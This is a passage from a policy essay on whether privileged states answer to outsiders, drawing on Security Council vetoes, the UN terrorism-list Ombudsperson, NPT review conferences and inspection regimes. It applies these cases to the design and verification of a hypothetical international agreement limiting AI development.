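| More than one candidate for the Assembly to choose from | In past selections the Council had recommended a single name |
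| More systematic contact with countries that its decisions affect, and timely consultation with those that supply peacekeepers | The ten elected members said the Council had yet to carry out fully its promises to consult the suppliers |

ACT, which campaigns for transparency, also asked for more informal conversation between Council members, including retreats without prepared speeches. The request was sensible, because members who only read statements to one another in public don't negotiate much.

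The delays in appointing committee and working group chairs are the clearest test of Note 507, in which the Council promised in 2017 to settle these appointments provisionally by October 1 of the preceding year. It didn't settle the 2025 appointments until May 29 of that year. Security Council Report's *Working Methods Open Debate* (2025) called this the longest impasse in the Council's history, and the one in 2026 lasted even longer. The main obstacle was a dispute over who should chair the committee on Iran sanctions. As a result of the delay, a working group on children in armed conflict built up a backlog of country reports on which it couldn't adopt conclusions. The broken promise was public, and the elected members condemned it in the chamber, but exposure didn't end the dispute among the members.

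Outsiders have had more success with the choice of Secretary-General. Before 2016 the Council picked a candidate almost entirely in private. Since then, candidates have published their plans and answered questions from all UN members in webcast sessions, and many diplomats thought that António Guterres's performance in these sessions helped him win. The Council still decides whom to recommend. In 2026 it held a straw poll that included a candidate who hadn't attended an Assembly session, and the Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, wrote to ask it not to consider such candidates. The American delegate told the August debate that the Council was free to consider them, and also accused Baerbock of overreach for polling the audience at a meeting with candidates.

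Baerbock therefore had something close to a contestation right, since her challenge received an answer, although the answer was no. However, the candidate who announced on August 18 agreed to meet the Assembly first. At its best, this kind of openness may leave the Council's power intact but make it awkward for candidates to avoid the people outside it.

At the same debate, French diplomats made the usual case for limiting openness, describing the Council as an executive organ that shouldn't become a platform for advocacy and calling for only "reasonable use" of open debates. Some closed meetings are clearly necessary. But they don't help members choose the chairs, whose appointment members had negotiated behind closed doors for over eight months.

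### Having to explain a veto

Ten years after the Small Five gave up, Liechtenstein led a group that obtained much of what they had wanted on explanations. In April 2022 the Assembly adopted resolution 76/262, the veto initiative, by consensus. It works in this order:

1. A permanent member casts a veto.
2. The Assembly must meet within ten working days to debate the situation, unless it is already holding an emergency special session on it.
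3. The Assembly invites the Council to send a special report at least 72 hours before the debate.
4. The member that cast the veto may speak first.

A permanent member that casts a veto doesn't have to speak in the General Assembly debate that follows, but Security Council Report found that every one had chosen to. Eighty-three states sponsored the resolution requiring these debates, including the United States, the United Kingdom and France. It exposed these three to little new scrutiny, because Britain and France hadn't cast a veto since 1989 and the Assembly already discussed American vetoes about Israel in a long-running emergency session. Russia had just vetoed a Security Council resolution on its own invasion of Ukraine. This fits the view that great powers accept scrutiny when it falls mainly on a rival.

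*General Assembly Engagement on Peace and Security in the 80th Session* (Gaston 2026) lists every veto since then. By September 2026, permanent members had used the veto on 20 occasions. Russia acted alone on eight, the United States alone on eight, and Russia and China together on four. The Assembly held 14 debates under the new procedure and took up the other six cases in emergency sessions. The initiative has worked almost perfectly as a way of getting great powers to give reasons in public.

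Openness doesn't seem to have made the permanent members veto less. Security Council Report counts 37 vetoed drafts between 2015 and 2024. About 20 of those came in the seven years before 2022, or just under three a year. After the Assembly adopted the resolution, vetoes were cast on about four and a half occasions a year, and the seven drafts vetoed in 2024 were the most since 1986. Philémon Yang, the Assembly's president in March 2025, regretted that vetoes had kept rising since 2022 and asked states to consider making the debates more binding (Global Issues, *UN Assembly President calls for just and lasting peace in Ukraine*, 2025).

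The debates may still have had some effect. The wars in Ukraine and Gaza would have produced many vetoes under any procedure, and nobody knows how many more there would have been without the debates. Vetoes later became rarer, with three occasions in 2025 and one in the first eight months of 2026. The debates may have contributed to this decline, but they had already been running for almost three years without any visible drop. The count also leaves out drafts that never came to a vote because a permanent member threatened to block them. Such a threat triggers no debate, so the procedure could even encourage permanent members to block drafts in private.

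The best candidate for a deterred veto is probably the American abstention of March 25, 2024, which let the Council demand a ceasefire in Gaza for Ramadan. The United States had vetoed several earlier texts and had defended one of those vetoes in the General Assembly three weeks before. But pressure from allies and its own voters, and a dispute with Israel over a planned offensive in Rafah, could also explain the abstention. The United States vetoed three more Gaza drafts over the next eighteen months, so any deterrent effect of having to explain its votes didn't last.

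In July 2022 Russia vetoed a longer renewal of an aid route into Syria. Four days later the Council adopted the six-month renewal that Russia had demanded, while the United States, Britain and France abstained. The General Assembly debated the veto nine days after that, too late to affect the outcome.

Having to explain a veto to the General Assembly puts little pressure on a state, because the Assembly can't impose anything in response. Russia told the Assembly that vetoes often come from "a tactical struggle" and a wish to make the opponent look bad, and no rule required this explanation to satisfy the Assembly. Gaston points out that the Assembly could do more with these debates. Many governments complained after the vetoes on Gaza in September 2025 and on shipping in the Strait of Hormuz in April 2026, but their complaints didn't lead to a resolution. The United Nations' *General Assembly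 Delegates Demand Overhaul of Security Council Veto* reports that delegates who reviewed the veto initiative in late 2025 welcomed the extra scrutiny but wanted stronger change.

Stronger rules don't necessarily bind the permanent members either. Under Article 27(3) of the Charter, a Council member that is party to a dispute must abstain from votes on settling it peacefully. Security Council Report cites eight cases of compliance between 1946 and 1951, and a scholar's count of 16 failures to comply between 1952 and 1990. Several states circulated a draft in 2025–26 to revive the rule, but didn't bring it to the Assembly that session. *G.A. Res. 76/262 on a Standing Mandate for a General Assembly Debate* recalls that the five permanent members also promised in 1945 that nobody should assume they would use the veto "willfully to obstruct" the Council. Outsiders can therefore quote a legal rule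 and a promise, but they can't penalise a permanent member that ignores them.

### Kadi and the Ombudsperson

The Council conceded much more over its terrorism list. In October 2001 its sanctions committee listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as an associate of Al-Qaida. Every UN member then had to freeze his assets. Kadi hadn't seen the evidence and had no one to appeal to. A government could ask the committee to remove him, but all fifteen members had to agree, so one objection could keep his assets frozen indefinitely.

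Switzerland, Germany, Sweden and others pressed for fairer treatment of listed people, and world leaders called for "fair and clear procedures" at a UN summit in 2005. The Council responded in December 2006 by creating a "focal point", an office that accepted petitions from listed people and passed them on to governments. The office could not investigate petitions or express a view on them.

Kadi had meanwhile sued in Europe, where a European Union regulation put the UN freeze into effect. A lower court dismissed his case in 2005 because it thought it could barely review a measure that came from the Council. In September 2008 the EU's highest court disagreed. It annulled the regulation as it applied to Kadi because nobody had told him the case against him or given him a chance to answer, and it allowed three months to fix this. It claimed no power over the Council's resolution itself. The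 European Commission sent Kadi a short summary of reasons, considered his reply and froze his assets again.

In December 2009 the Council created an Ombudsperson, an independent official to whom people on the Al-Qaida sanctions list can apply for removal. The resolution creating the office mentioned "challenges, both legal and otherwise" to the sanctions. At first the Ombudsperson could gather information, talk to the petitioner and set out the arguments to the committee, but couldn't recommend an outcome. When a European court annulled the second freeze on Kadi's assets in September 2010, it noted that removal still required the committee's unanimous consent.

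In June 2011 the Council made it harder for a single member to block a removal. Once the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the name now comes off the list after 60 days unless all fifteen committee members agree to keep it or one of them refers the case to the full Council. A member that objects alone therefore has to do so openly, whereas before it could keep someone on the list by doing nothing. The committee removed Kadi in October 2012. In July 2013 the EU's highest court upheld his second court victory because the authorities had produced no evidence for the allegations against him.

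By the early 2020s the Ombudsperson's office had completed roughly ninety cases, and about seven in ten had ended in removal from the list. More than fifty people and over two dozen companies and charities were removed. In the office's first decade the committee never overruled a recommendation to delist. These figures don't prove that most listings were wrong, since people with good cases are more likely to apply and some petitioners had since cut their ties with Al-Qaida. But they do show a measurable change in how the Council treats outsiders, and twenty years of Note 507 have hardly produced a comparable one.

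The courts succeeded because they could block enforcement that the Council needed. The Council relies on national authorities to freeze money, and a freeze that Europe doesn't apply leaves a very large gap. Britain and France were also both in the EU at the time, so two permanent members faced court orders at home that conflicted with their UN obligations. Britain's Supreme Court struck down part of the country's rules for freezing terrorist assets in January 2010. The United States wasn't subject to any of these courts, but it wanted the sanctions to keep working, and accepting an Ombudsperson was a small concession toward that.

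This history supports Karlsson Schaffer's claim that reasons matter when someone can penalise bad ones. It also partly supports the view that members answer only to one another, since the pressure reached the Council largely through two of its permanent members. But those two governments had defended the freeze in court. A private person and a group of judges compelled them to act, which we wouldn't expect if members answered only to one another. The earlier requests also helped, because Switzerland and its allies had worked out what a fairer procedure might look like, and the Council could draw on their proposals when it needed one quickly.

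The Ombudsperson covers only the list for Al-Qaida and Islamic State. People on other UN sanctions lists must use the focal point. The Council strengthened the focal point in 2024, but the ten elected members were still asking for better due process in August 2026. Ombudspersons have complained that their contracts don't properly protect their independence. The Ombudsperson's procedure is also only for individuals and organisations. A country under sanctions can speak to the Council under rule 37, but it can't apply to anyone independent to have the sanctions removed.

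A two-power AI agreement could face the same kind of pressure wherever it relied on other countries to carry it out. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-making machines. If the agreement needed Dutch officials to refuse a sale, a Dutch court might require them to tell the buyer why and let it reply. Foreign courts would not have this leverage if the two powers could enforce everything with their own chips, companies and customs officers.

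## Whether reports and review conferences have moved the nuclear powers

Unlike the UN Charter, the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives its less privileged members a promise of disarmament and a regular conference where they can judge whether the privileged states have kept it. The treaty's five recognised nuclear powers are also the permanent members of the Security Council. The treaty has 191 parties and has been in force since 1970, so its record is probably the longest test of whether reports and reviews can restrain great powers.

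### The unequal bargain

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. Every other party renounces nuclear weapons and accepts international inspection of its civilian nuclear material. In return, it receives a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise about disarmament.

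That promise is in Article VI, under which each party must "pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures" to end the arms race at an early date and to disarm. The article sets no deadline and no number of warheads. Hartwell (2026), of the British think tank BASIC, points out in *Reporting Practices in the NPT* that nobody checks whether the five comply, so national reports have become the main way of judging progress.

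Each of the five can also veto any amendment to the treaty. The review conferences, held every five years, work by consensus, so any party, including each of the five, can block a conclusion. The main exception was the decision, due 25 years after the treaty took effect, on whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. That required only a simple majority, and the five couldn't veto the result.

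### The vote of 1995

The five nuclear powers wanted an indefinite extension. A United Nations (1995) record lists three proposals. Canada submitted one for an indefinite extension on behalf of 103 states, and eight more states later sponsored it. Indonesia and ten others, later joined by three more, proposed extension for a series of fixed periods. Mexico submitted its own text.

Canada's side clearly had the votes. But a divided vote could have damaged the treaty's authority, so the five nuclear powers had a reason to make concessions. The conference's president, Jayantha Dhanapala, avoided a vote by getting everyone to agree that a majority for indefinite extension existed. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, calls this solution ingenious.

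In exchange, the parties adopted stronger reviews, a set of disarmament objectives and a resolution on the Middle East. BASIC's *Transparency and Accountability at the 2026 NPT* (2026) calls this "permanence with accountability". Some states argued afterwards that the extension depended on the five nuclear powers keeping their commitments, but the decision contains no such condition.

The non-nuclear states had given up their next vote, which would have come in 2020 under the rolling 25-year extension that the Acronym Institute describes as the likely alternative. Under the disarmament objectives, the five nuclear powers were also asked to exercise "utmost restraint" over nuclear testing, but China carried out a test four days after the decision, and in June France announced that it would resume testing in the Pacific.

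It's easy to exaggerate the leverage the non-nuclear states lost. Ending the treaty would have freed their neighbours to build nuclear weapons, and Japan or South Korea had more reason to fear that than the United States did. They could more credibly threaten to extend the treaty for a short period than to let it end.

### What the five promised

The next two successful conferences added detail. In 2000 the parties agreed on 13 practical steps towards disarmament, and in 2010 on a plan of 64 actions, 22 of them about disarmament. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Materials from Previous Review Conferences* (2026) reprints the texts, so readers can compare the main promises with the results.

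| Year | Promise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Finish negotiating a ban on nuclear tests "no later than 1996" | States could sign it from September 24, 1996, but it still isn't in force |
| 2000 | Start negotiating a ban on producing nuclear material for weapons, and aim to finish within five years | No treaty |
| 2000 | An "unequivocal undertaking" by the five to eliminate their arsenals | All five still have them |
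| 2000 | Bring the US-Russian START II treaty into force and preserve the treaty limiting missile defences | START II never took effect, and the United States left the missile-defence treaty in 2002 |
| 2010 | Ratify the test ban "with all expediency" | The United States and China haven't, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 |
| 2010 | Hold a conference in 2012 on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction | The organisers postponed it, and it didn't meet in that form |
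| 2010 | Report in 2014 on steps towards disarmament | All five reported |
| 2010 | Agree on a standard reporting form "as soon as possible" | The five agreed on common headings but not on which figures to give |

Four of these promises had dates. The five met the deadlines for the test-ban text and the 2014 reports, but the other two deadlines passed without a result. The five weren't solely to blame for the failure to ban production of weapons material, since Pakistan, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, has used the consensus rule at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva to block negotiations. A deadline lets outsiders say exactly when a promise was broken, which they can't do with an undertaking to disarm at some unstated time.

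### Four failed conferences

The 2005 conference failed partly because the parties couldn't agree on what they were reviewing. The Bush administration no longer accepted several of the 13 steps and didn't want the conference to judge it by them. Delegates needed more than two of the four weeks to settle the agenda and divide up the work, and they produced no agreed conclusions.

The review conferences of 2015 and 2022 also failed. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) traces the first failure to American opposition to a plan for a conference on the Middle East, and the second to Russia's objections to mentioning its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. It also describes how the latest conference failed on May 22, 2026.

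The immediate obstacle was a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on it, but Iran rejected it and also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities. The president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the draft to the conference.

Goodman (2026) argues in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that a single regional issue deadlocked the conference, as in 2015 and 2022, and that reviews shouldn't focus on such issues. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five nuclear powers for refusing to talk seriously about disarmament. I think Chatham House's account explains more. A compromise over Iran might have produced an agreed document, but the five had already removed most of its substance.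 Flatoff and Kimball report that the five worked together "methodically" to remove specific commitments, even while quarrelling over one another's arsenals.

The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what was cut or weakened between the first draft and the last. The losses include criticism of the five nuclear powers for expanding and modernising their arsenals, a call for a successor to the last US-Russian arms treaty, and the principle that extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely doesn't entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. The non-nuclear states still kept a passage supporting the test ban, despite a US attempt to delete it.

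Each draft also reduced the scrutiny that the five nuclear powers' reports would face. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) says that earlier versions required the five to present their reports for open discussion in every five-year cycle. The last version required this only in the next cycle, at a "private plenary" that would probably have excluded campaign groups, and it no longer mentioned interactive discussion. After the draft failed, the United States proposed adopting the section on reviews as a separate decision. Japan agreed, but Russia and China refused to separate it from the rest.

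Viet could have put the text to the conference, where any government that objected would have had to block it in public. He stayed neutral by withholding it, but he also spared both governments the embarrassment of doing so. The Security Council's terrorism committee became fairer partly because a member that wanted to keep a name on the list had to object openly.

The five nuclear powers don't seem very worried when a review conference fails. RIA Novosti (2026) reported that Russia's foreign ministry said the lack of a final document was no tragedy. The next review conference will be in 2031.

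### What the five disclose

The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, a group of twelve non-nuclear states that includes Japan, Mexico and Nigeria, has tried since 2012 to get the five to publish comparable figures. Its *Enhancing transparency for nuclear disarmament, non-proliferation and strengthening accountability* (2025) repeats the five items the group wants in the nuclear powers' reports. The table compares these items with what the five have published there or elsewhere.

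| Item requested | What the five have published |
|---|---|
| Number, type and status of warheads | The United States has published totals, such as 3,748 in September 2023. Britain gives a ceiling of 260, and France said in 2020 that it had fewer than 300. Russia and China give no total. |
| Number and type of missiles, bombers and other delivery vehicles | The United States and Russia exchanged detailed counts under the New START treaty until 2023. Britain and France describe their forces. China gives no full count. |
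| Weapons dismantled | The United States has published yearly figures. The others mostly describe their policies or past cuts. |
| Nuclear material produced for weapons | The United States and Britain have published historical totals. The other three haven't. |
| Steps to reduce the role of nuclear weapons in military policy | All five describe their policies, in very different detail. |

The five instead designed their own format, which has sections on disarmament, non-proliferation, peaceful uses and other measures but doesn't require standard figures. They also spent about four years on a glossary of 227 nuclear terms. Hartwell found that their reports to the 2022 conference all followed the same outline, but some contained data and history while others contained mainly policy statements. The New Agenda Coalition, another group of non-nuclear states, had called the reports "inconsistent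 and patchy". The UK government's *UK National Report for the 11th Review Conference* still uses the five's format.

The nuclear powers differ in how much they resist disclosure. Mukhatzhanova (2026) reports in *Transparency and Accountability* that Britain and France have led on the issue by discussing drafts of their reports with other states, and that the United States has been fairly positive. Russia sees little need for change, and China, traditionally the most secretive, has resisted formal discussions of the reports.

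China and Russia demand in return that non-nuclear allies of the United States report on the role American weapons play in their defence. It's a reasonable request, since those weapons protect some of the countries that ask for transparency. But the allies reply that it would create a third class of state that the treaty doesn't recognise. Mukhatzhanova identifies China's disagreement with the allies as the main reason a preparatory meeting in 2025 couldn't adopt a decision on stronger reviews.

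The non-nuclear states also don't report diligently. Hartwell counts 41 reports from them in 2022, out of more than 180 countries, and some were a page long. But they are subject to inspections from which the five nuclear powers are mostly exempt.

Review conferences have probably influenced when the five disclose information. The United States announced the size of its stockpile on the opening day of the 2010 conference, and Britain published a ceiling on its stockpile before the conference ended. Neither disclosure created a lasting duty. The first Trump administration stopped publishing the American figure, and the Biden administration resumed in 2021. That same year, Britain raised its ceiling and stopped publishing the number of warheads it keeps ready for use.

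### Did the reviews reduce the arsenals?

By independent estimates, the world had a little under 40,000 warheads when the treaty took effect in 1970 and about 70,000 at the 1986 peak. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted 12,241 in January 2025, according to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper. That total includes several thousand retired warheads and the arsenals of four countries besides the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states. Dawn also quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, as saying that numbers were starting to rise in all five.

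The nuclear arsenals grew through the first three review conferences and shrank when the Cold War ended. If the reviews caused the later cuts, one might expect deeper cuts after conferences that agreed on new promises than after those that failed. The declassified American figures, which exclude retired warheads, allow a rough test.

| Period | Conference at the start | US warheads | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
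| 1990–1995 | Failed | 21,392 to 10,904 | −49% |
| 1995–2000 | Agreed on disarmament objectives | 10,904 to 10,577 | −3% |
| 2000–2005 | Agreed on 13 steps | 10,577 to 8,360 | −21% |
| 2005–2010 | Failed | 8,360 to 5,066 | −39% |
| 2010–2015 | Agreed on 64 actions | 5,066 to 4,571 | −10% |
| 2015–2020 | Failed | 4,571 to 3,750 | −18% |

The two deepest cuts, of 49 and 39 percent, both followed failed conferences. I don't think failure causes disarmament. Six periods in one country are a small sample, and warheads may leave the stockpile years after a president decides to retire them. But the pattern is hard to explain if agreed review documents drove the cuts.

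Bargaining with Moscow explains the American cuts better than reports and review conferences do. In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the first START treaty, and George H.W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev announced matching withdrawals of short-range nuclear weapons. George W. Bush roughly halved the American stockpile and signed another treaty with Russia in 2002, while rejecting parts of the 13 disarmament steps agreed at the 2000 review conference. Even that conference credited earlier cuts to measures that governments had taken "unilaterally or bilaterally".

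China has the same Article VI duty as the United States and has sat through the same reviews since it joined the NPT in 1992, but it has never had a treaty with a rival that limits its warheads. Its arsenal has grown from a few hundred to about 600. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, so those two countries now have no treaty limits either.

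There is some evidence for the reviews too:

- Britain and France cut their arsenals without a treaty between them and cited their disarmament duties when they did so. Britain paired its 2006 decision to replace its nuclear submarines with a cut of about a fifth in its operational warheads, which helped it answer critics who said the new submarines broke Article VI. Both countries also saved money and faced a much smaller Russian threat than before.
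- The parties set the 1996 deadline for the test ban as part of the 1995 bargain, and negotiators met it. Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995* suggests that strong American support for the ban before the conference probably helped to secure the extension. So at least one of the five was making concessions while the others still had a vote to cast.
- The five had not announced a nuclear explosion for nearly thirty years when the 2026 conference met, although the United States accuses China of a secret test in 2020. Their own interests partly explain this restraint, particularly for the United States, which had already carried out more than a thousand tests.

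On balance, this record fits the view that privileged states respond mainly to one another. The reviews may have encouraged smaller concessions and made the test ban harder to abandon, but they haven't stopped any of the five from expanding its arsenal once it decided to.

### The prohibition treaty

By 2017 many non-nuclear states had lost patience. They negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and 122 countries voted to adopt it. It bans all parties from possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, and gives none of them special status. A nuclear power may join if it agrees to destroy its weapons by a deadline. The treaty took effect in January 2021.

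Unlike Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) gives its supporters a clear rule against nuclear weapons and a forum where the five NPT nuclear-weapon states can't block decisions. Its parties must also help people harmed by nuclear tests and may not host another country's nuclear weapons. The last draft at the 2026 NPT review conference even acknowledged the treaty. *TPNW First Review Conference 2026* (Perera, 2026) counts 101 states behind the TPNW and reports that its own first review conference reached nine decisions by consensus. Agreement was much easier there because none of the parties had to give up a weapon.

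No nuclear-armed state has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, so it doesn't bind any of them, and their steady objections make it unlikely to bind them as customary law. Nor has it led them to reduce their arsenals. Its supporters have also stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they still go without nuclear weapons, which is what the five nuclear powers recognized by that treaty most want from them.

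States without nuclear weapons could threaten to leave the treaty. *The 2026 Review Conference on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation* (Hanson, 2026) includes withdrawal by disillusioned states among the possible futures, along with growing support for the prohibition treaty. But a country that left might frighten its neighbours more than it frightened the United States or Russia. The Marshall Islands instead tried to enforce the disarmament duty in court.

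### Designing a vote that the privileged could lose

Excluded states negotiating an AI agreement could avoid some of these weaknesses. They could refuse a promise to "pursue the sharing of benefits in good faith" and ask instead for a measurable one, such as access to a named class of medical models by January 1, 2030. They could also specify which figures the AI powers must report each year, before those powers design their own reporting form.

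More importantly, the excluded states could keep a vote on renewal. Suppose the United States and China may train models above a certain size, a hundred other countries agree not to, and a majority of those hundred must vote to renew the arrangement every five years. The two powers would then have a reason to keep their promises before each vote, as the nuclear powers had in 1995. The 25 years that the Non-Proliferation Treaty ran before its vote would be far too long for AI.

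The vote could cover only the two powers' privilege. If they lost, the limit on everyone else would remain and apply to them too. The vote shouldn't put the whole agreement at risk, because outsiders would hesitate to bring back an unrestricted race.

Washington and Beijing would resist such a clause and might ignore a vote they lost. They could also buy votes with aid or cheap chips. But if they broke the rule after losing, the other parties could treat that as a breach and stop observing the limit. That would matter to Washington and Beijing only if some of those countries could realistically build large models, or if the agreement needed their help to stop others from doing so.

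## Whether inspectors can reach the privileged states

The nuclear powers write their own disarmament reports, and outsiders can't check most of the figures. Independent inspection could solve that problem if inspectors can enter the relevant sites and tell someone outside what they found. Three existing regimes handle access and reporting very differently.

| | Nuclear safeguards in the five nuclear powers | Chemical Weapons Convention | Antarctic Treaty |
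|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects? | International Atomic Energy Agency staff | Staff of the treaty's own organisation | Nationals of any party with full voting rights |
| Who chooses the site? | The agency, from a list that the state draws up | The organisation, among declared sites, or another party that issues a challenge | The inspecting party |
| Who may refuse? | The state, by keeping a site off the list | Nobody at declared sites, though three-quarters of the executive council can stop a challenge | Nobody |
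| Who sees the findings? | The state sees the details, and the public gets a brief conclusion | The report on a challenge inspection would go to all parties | All parties and the public |

### Nuclear safeguards by invitation

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. When governments were negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty, West Germany and Japan worried that inspections would burden their nuclear industries while American and British competitors escaped them. To reassure them, President Lyndon Johnson offered in 1967 to open American civilian plants to the IAEA. All five nuclear powers had made similar "voluntary offer" agreements by 1989.

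Under these agreements, the state lists eligible facilities and the IAEA picks which ones to inspect. The United States has listed nearly 300. In recent years the agency has usually picked one of them, a plutonium store in South Carolina. It inspects about a dozen facilities across all five countries, while it visited more than 1,300 worldwide in 2024.

A non-nuclear state such as Japan must declare all its nuclear material in peaceful use and accept inspection wherever the material is. Japan has also accepted an additional protocol, which lets inspectors ask to see other places at a day's notice, or two hours' notice if they are already on the site. A state that breaks these rules can be referred to the Security Council, as North Korea was in 1993 after it refused to let inspectors into two suspected waste sites.

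The five nuclear powers have additional protocols too, but the IAEA (2024) says its safeguards there cover declared material in selected facilities. Its conclusion for 2024 was limited to that material, which it found had remained in peaceful activities or, in the fuller wording reported by the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, "had been withdrawn from safeguards as provided for in the agreements". The agreements therefore allow a nuclear power to remove material from inspection.

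The IAEA sensibly inspects so little because its budget is small and counting fuel rods in a country that already has thousands of warheads doesn't prevent it from making more. But outsiders mainly want to know about the warheads, and the agreements exclude all military sites. The United States, Russia and the IAEA came closer to a useful check in 1996, when they began designing equipment that could confirm that a sealed container held weapons plutonium without revealing the weapon's design. They built prototypes, but the project ended in 2002 before any inspector had used the equipment on a real stockpile.

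An AI regime with voluntary offers might work the same way. The United States could list forty commercial data centres, leave out the one where a company was training its best model, and let inspectors choose three from the list. Every conclusion the inspectors published would be true, but none would cover the omitted centre.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention binds every party equally, so the states with the most weapons when it took effect in 1997 had the most for inspectors to check. They had to declare their stockpiles and destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watched. The inspectors stayed at the destruction plants whenever the plants were operating.

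Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents and the United States nearly 28,000. The convention gave them until April 2007 to destroy everything, with a possible extension of up to five years. Both took the full extension and still missed the new deadline of April 2012, when the United States had destroyed about 90 percent of its stockpile and Russia a little over 60 percent.

In late 2011, the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention expected Russia and the United States to miss the deadline for destroying their chemical weapons. They voted 101 to 1, with Iran opposed, to let both countries finish late if they reported regularly on their progress and accepted visits from other governments' representatives. Russia finished in September 2017 and the United States in July 2023, more than eleven years late. The OPCW verified the destruction in both countries.

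In 1985, long before the Chemical Weapons Convention existed, the US Congress ordered the destruction of most of the American chemical weapons stockpile, so that decision did not come from the convention's inspectors. Safety rules and local opposition to burning the weapons caused much of the later delay, and Russia needed foreign money to build its destruction plants. Because of the inspectors, a state such as Peru could know that the declared weapons were gone without having to trust either government. No party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty has comparable knowledge about any American or Russian nuclear warhead.

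Routine inspections cover only what a state declares. For everything else the convention provides a challenge inspection, which would work like this:

1. Any party names a place in another party's territory and explains what it suspects.
2. The OPCW tells the accused state where inspectors will arrive at least twelve hours before they do.
3. The executive council has twelve hours to stop the inspection as frivolous or abusive, which takes 31 of its 41 votes.
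4. The accused state can cover secret equipment, under rules known as managed access, but it can't refuse the inspection.
5. The inspectors' final report goes to all parties.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, Costa Rica could have inspectors sent to an American military base by requesting a challenge inspection, but no government has requested one in nearly thirty years. After the 2018 nerve agent poisoning in Salisbury, Britain blamed Russia, which denies responsibility. Britain asked the OPCW to help identify the poison in England but didn't demand an inspection in Russia.

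Governments have several reasons not to request a challenge inspection. An accuser may have to reveal its intelligence, the suspect may have time to move the evidence, and inspectors who find nothing may seem to clear a guilty state. The accused state can also retaliate by requesting an inspection of its accuser. Defenders of the procedure argue that it deters cheating just by existing. That may be true, but nobody can test it, and a procedure that has gone unused since 1997 probably deters less each year.

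The 1998 US law implementing the convention also lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, although the convention contains no such exception. The same law forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country for analysis.

Great powers can also put pressure on the inspecting body, and a director who displeases them can lose his job. In 2002 the United States, which paid more than a fifth of the OPCW's budget, led a campaign to remove its first director-general, José Bustani, whom it accused of mismanagement. Bustani had been trying to bring Iraq into the convention as Washington prepared for a possible war there. The parties dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international labour tribunal ruled the next year that the dismissal was unlawful, but he didn't get his job back.

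### Antarctica

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 has by far the simplest rule. It bans military bases and nuclear explosions on the continent, and Article VII lets each consultative party (one with full voting rights) appoint its own inspectors. The host can't stop them from entering any station at any time or from inspecting ships and aircraft loading or unloading in Antarctica. A later environmental agreement requires the inspecting party to send its report to the host for comment before it goes to all parties and to the public.

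Great powers have accepted these inspections from the start. New Zealand inspected American stations in 1963, and American inspectors visited the Soviet stations at Mirny and Vostok a few weeks later. Parties have since carried out about sixty inspections, many covering several stations. In 2012 the United States and Russia inspected stations together, including a Chinese one. In 2020 an American team visited a station that China was building on Inexpressible Island.

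The published reports mostly cover fuel storage, waste and environmental paperwork. None has revealed a banned military base, so we don't know what would happen if inspectors found one, except that the treaty provides no penalty.

Only 29 countries are consultative parties, and a newcomer must do substantial research in Antarctica to become one. Inspectors also need a ship or an aircraft, so a few wealthy countries carry out most inspections. Poorer parties can join them, as the Czech Republic joined a British inspection in 2014–15. Countries outside the treaty may not inspect, but they can read the inspection reports.

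Critics usually object that Antarctica is a poor model because the great powers had little to hide there, and they are largely right. The United States and the Soviet Union were willing to open their weather stations because their missiles were elsewhere, and a frontier data centre is much more like a missile site. Still, the Soviet Union had resisted on-site inspection for years before accepting it in Antarctica, where the same rule applied to both sides. The chemical weapons inspections also came with equal rules. By contrast, the five nuclear powers, which have a privileged status under their treaty, accept inspection only where they choose.

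### Ways to check limits on AI

An agreement to limit AI development would need inspectors who could tell whether a company had trained a forbidden model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways they might do this. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, covers much of the same material. Both concentrate on computing hardware because it is physical, countable and hard to copy. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips.

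Inspectors would first have to find the chips. They could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that nobody moves them. Alternatively, they could estimate each chip's location by timing its replies to servers around the world, since a reply from farther away takes longer. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret digital key, but anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

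Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips from the factory is more reliable than searching for secret data centres. Developers can increasingly spread one training run over many small sites, and a small site is easy to hide. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that a developer could also rent computing power in another country, which controls based on where chips are shipped would not cover.

Inspectors must next learn what the chips are doing. A data centre could record every job, and inspectors could rerun a sample to check the record. They would then check whether there was enough unexplained chip time for a forbidden training run.

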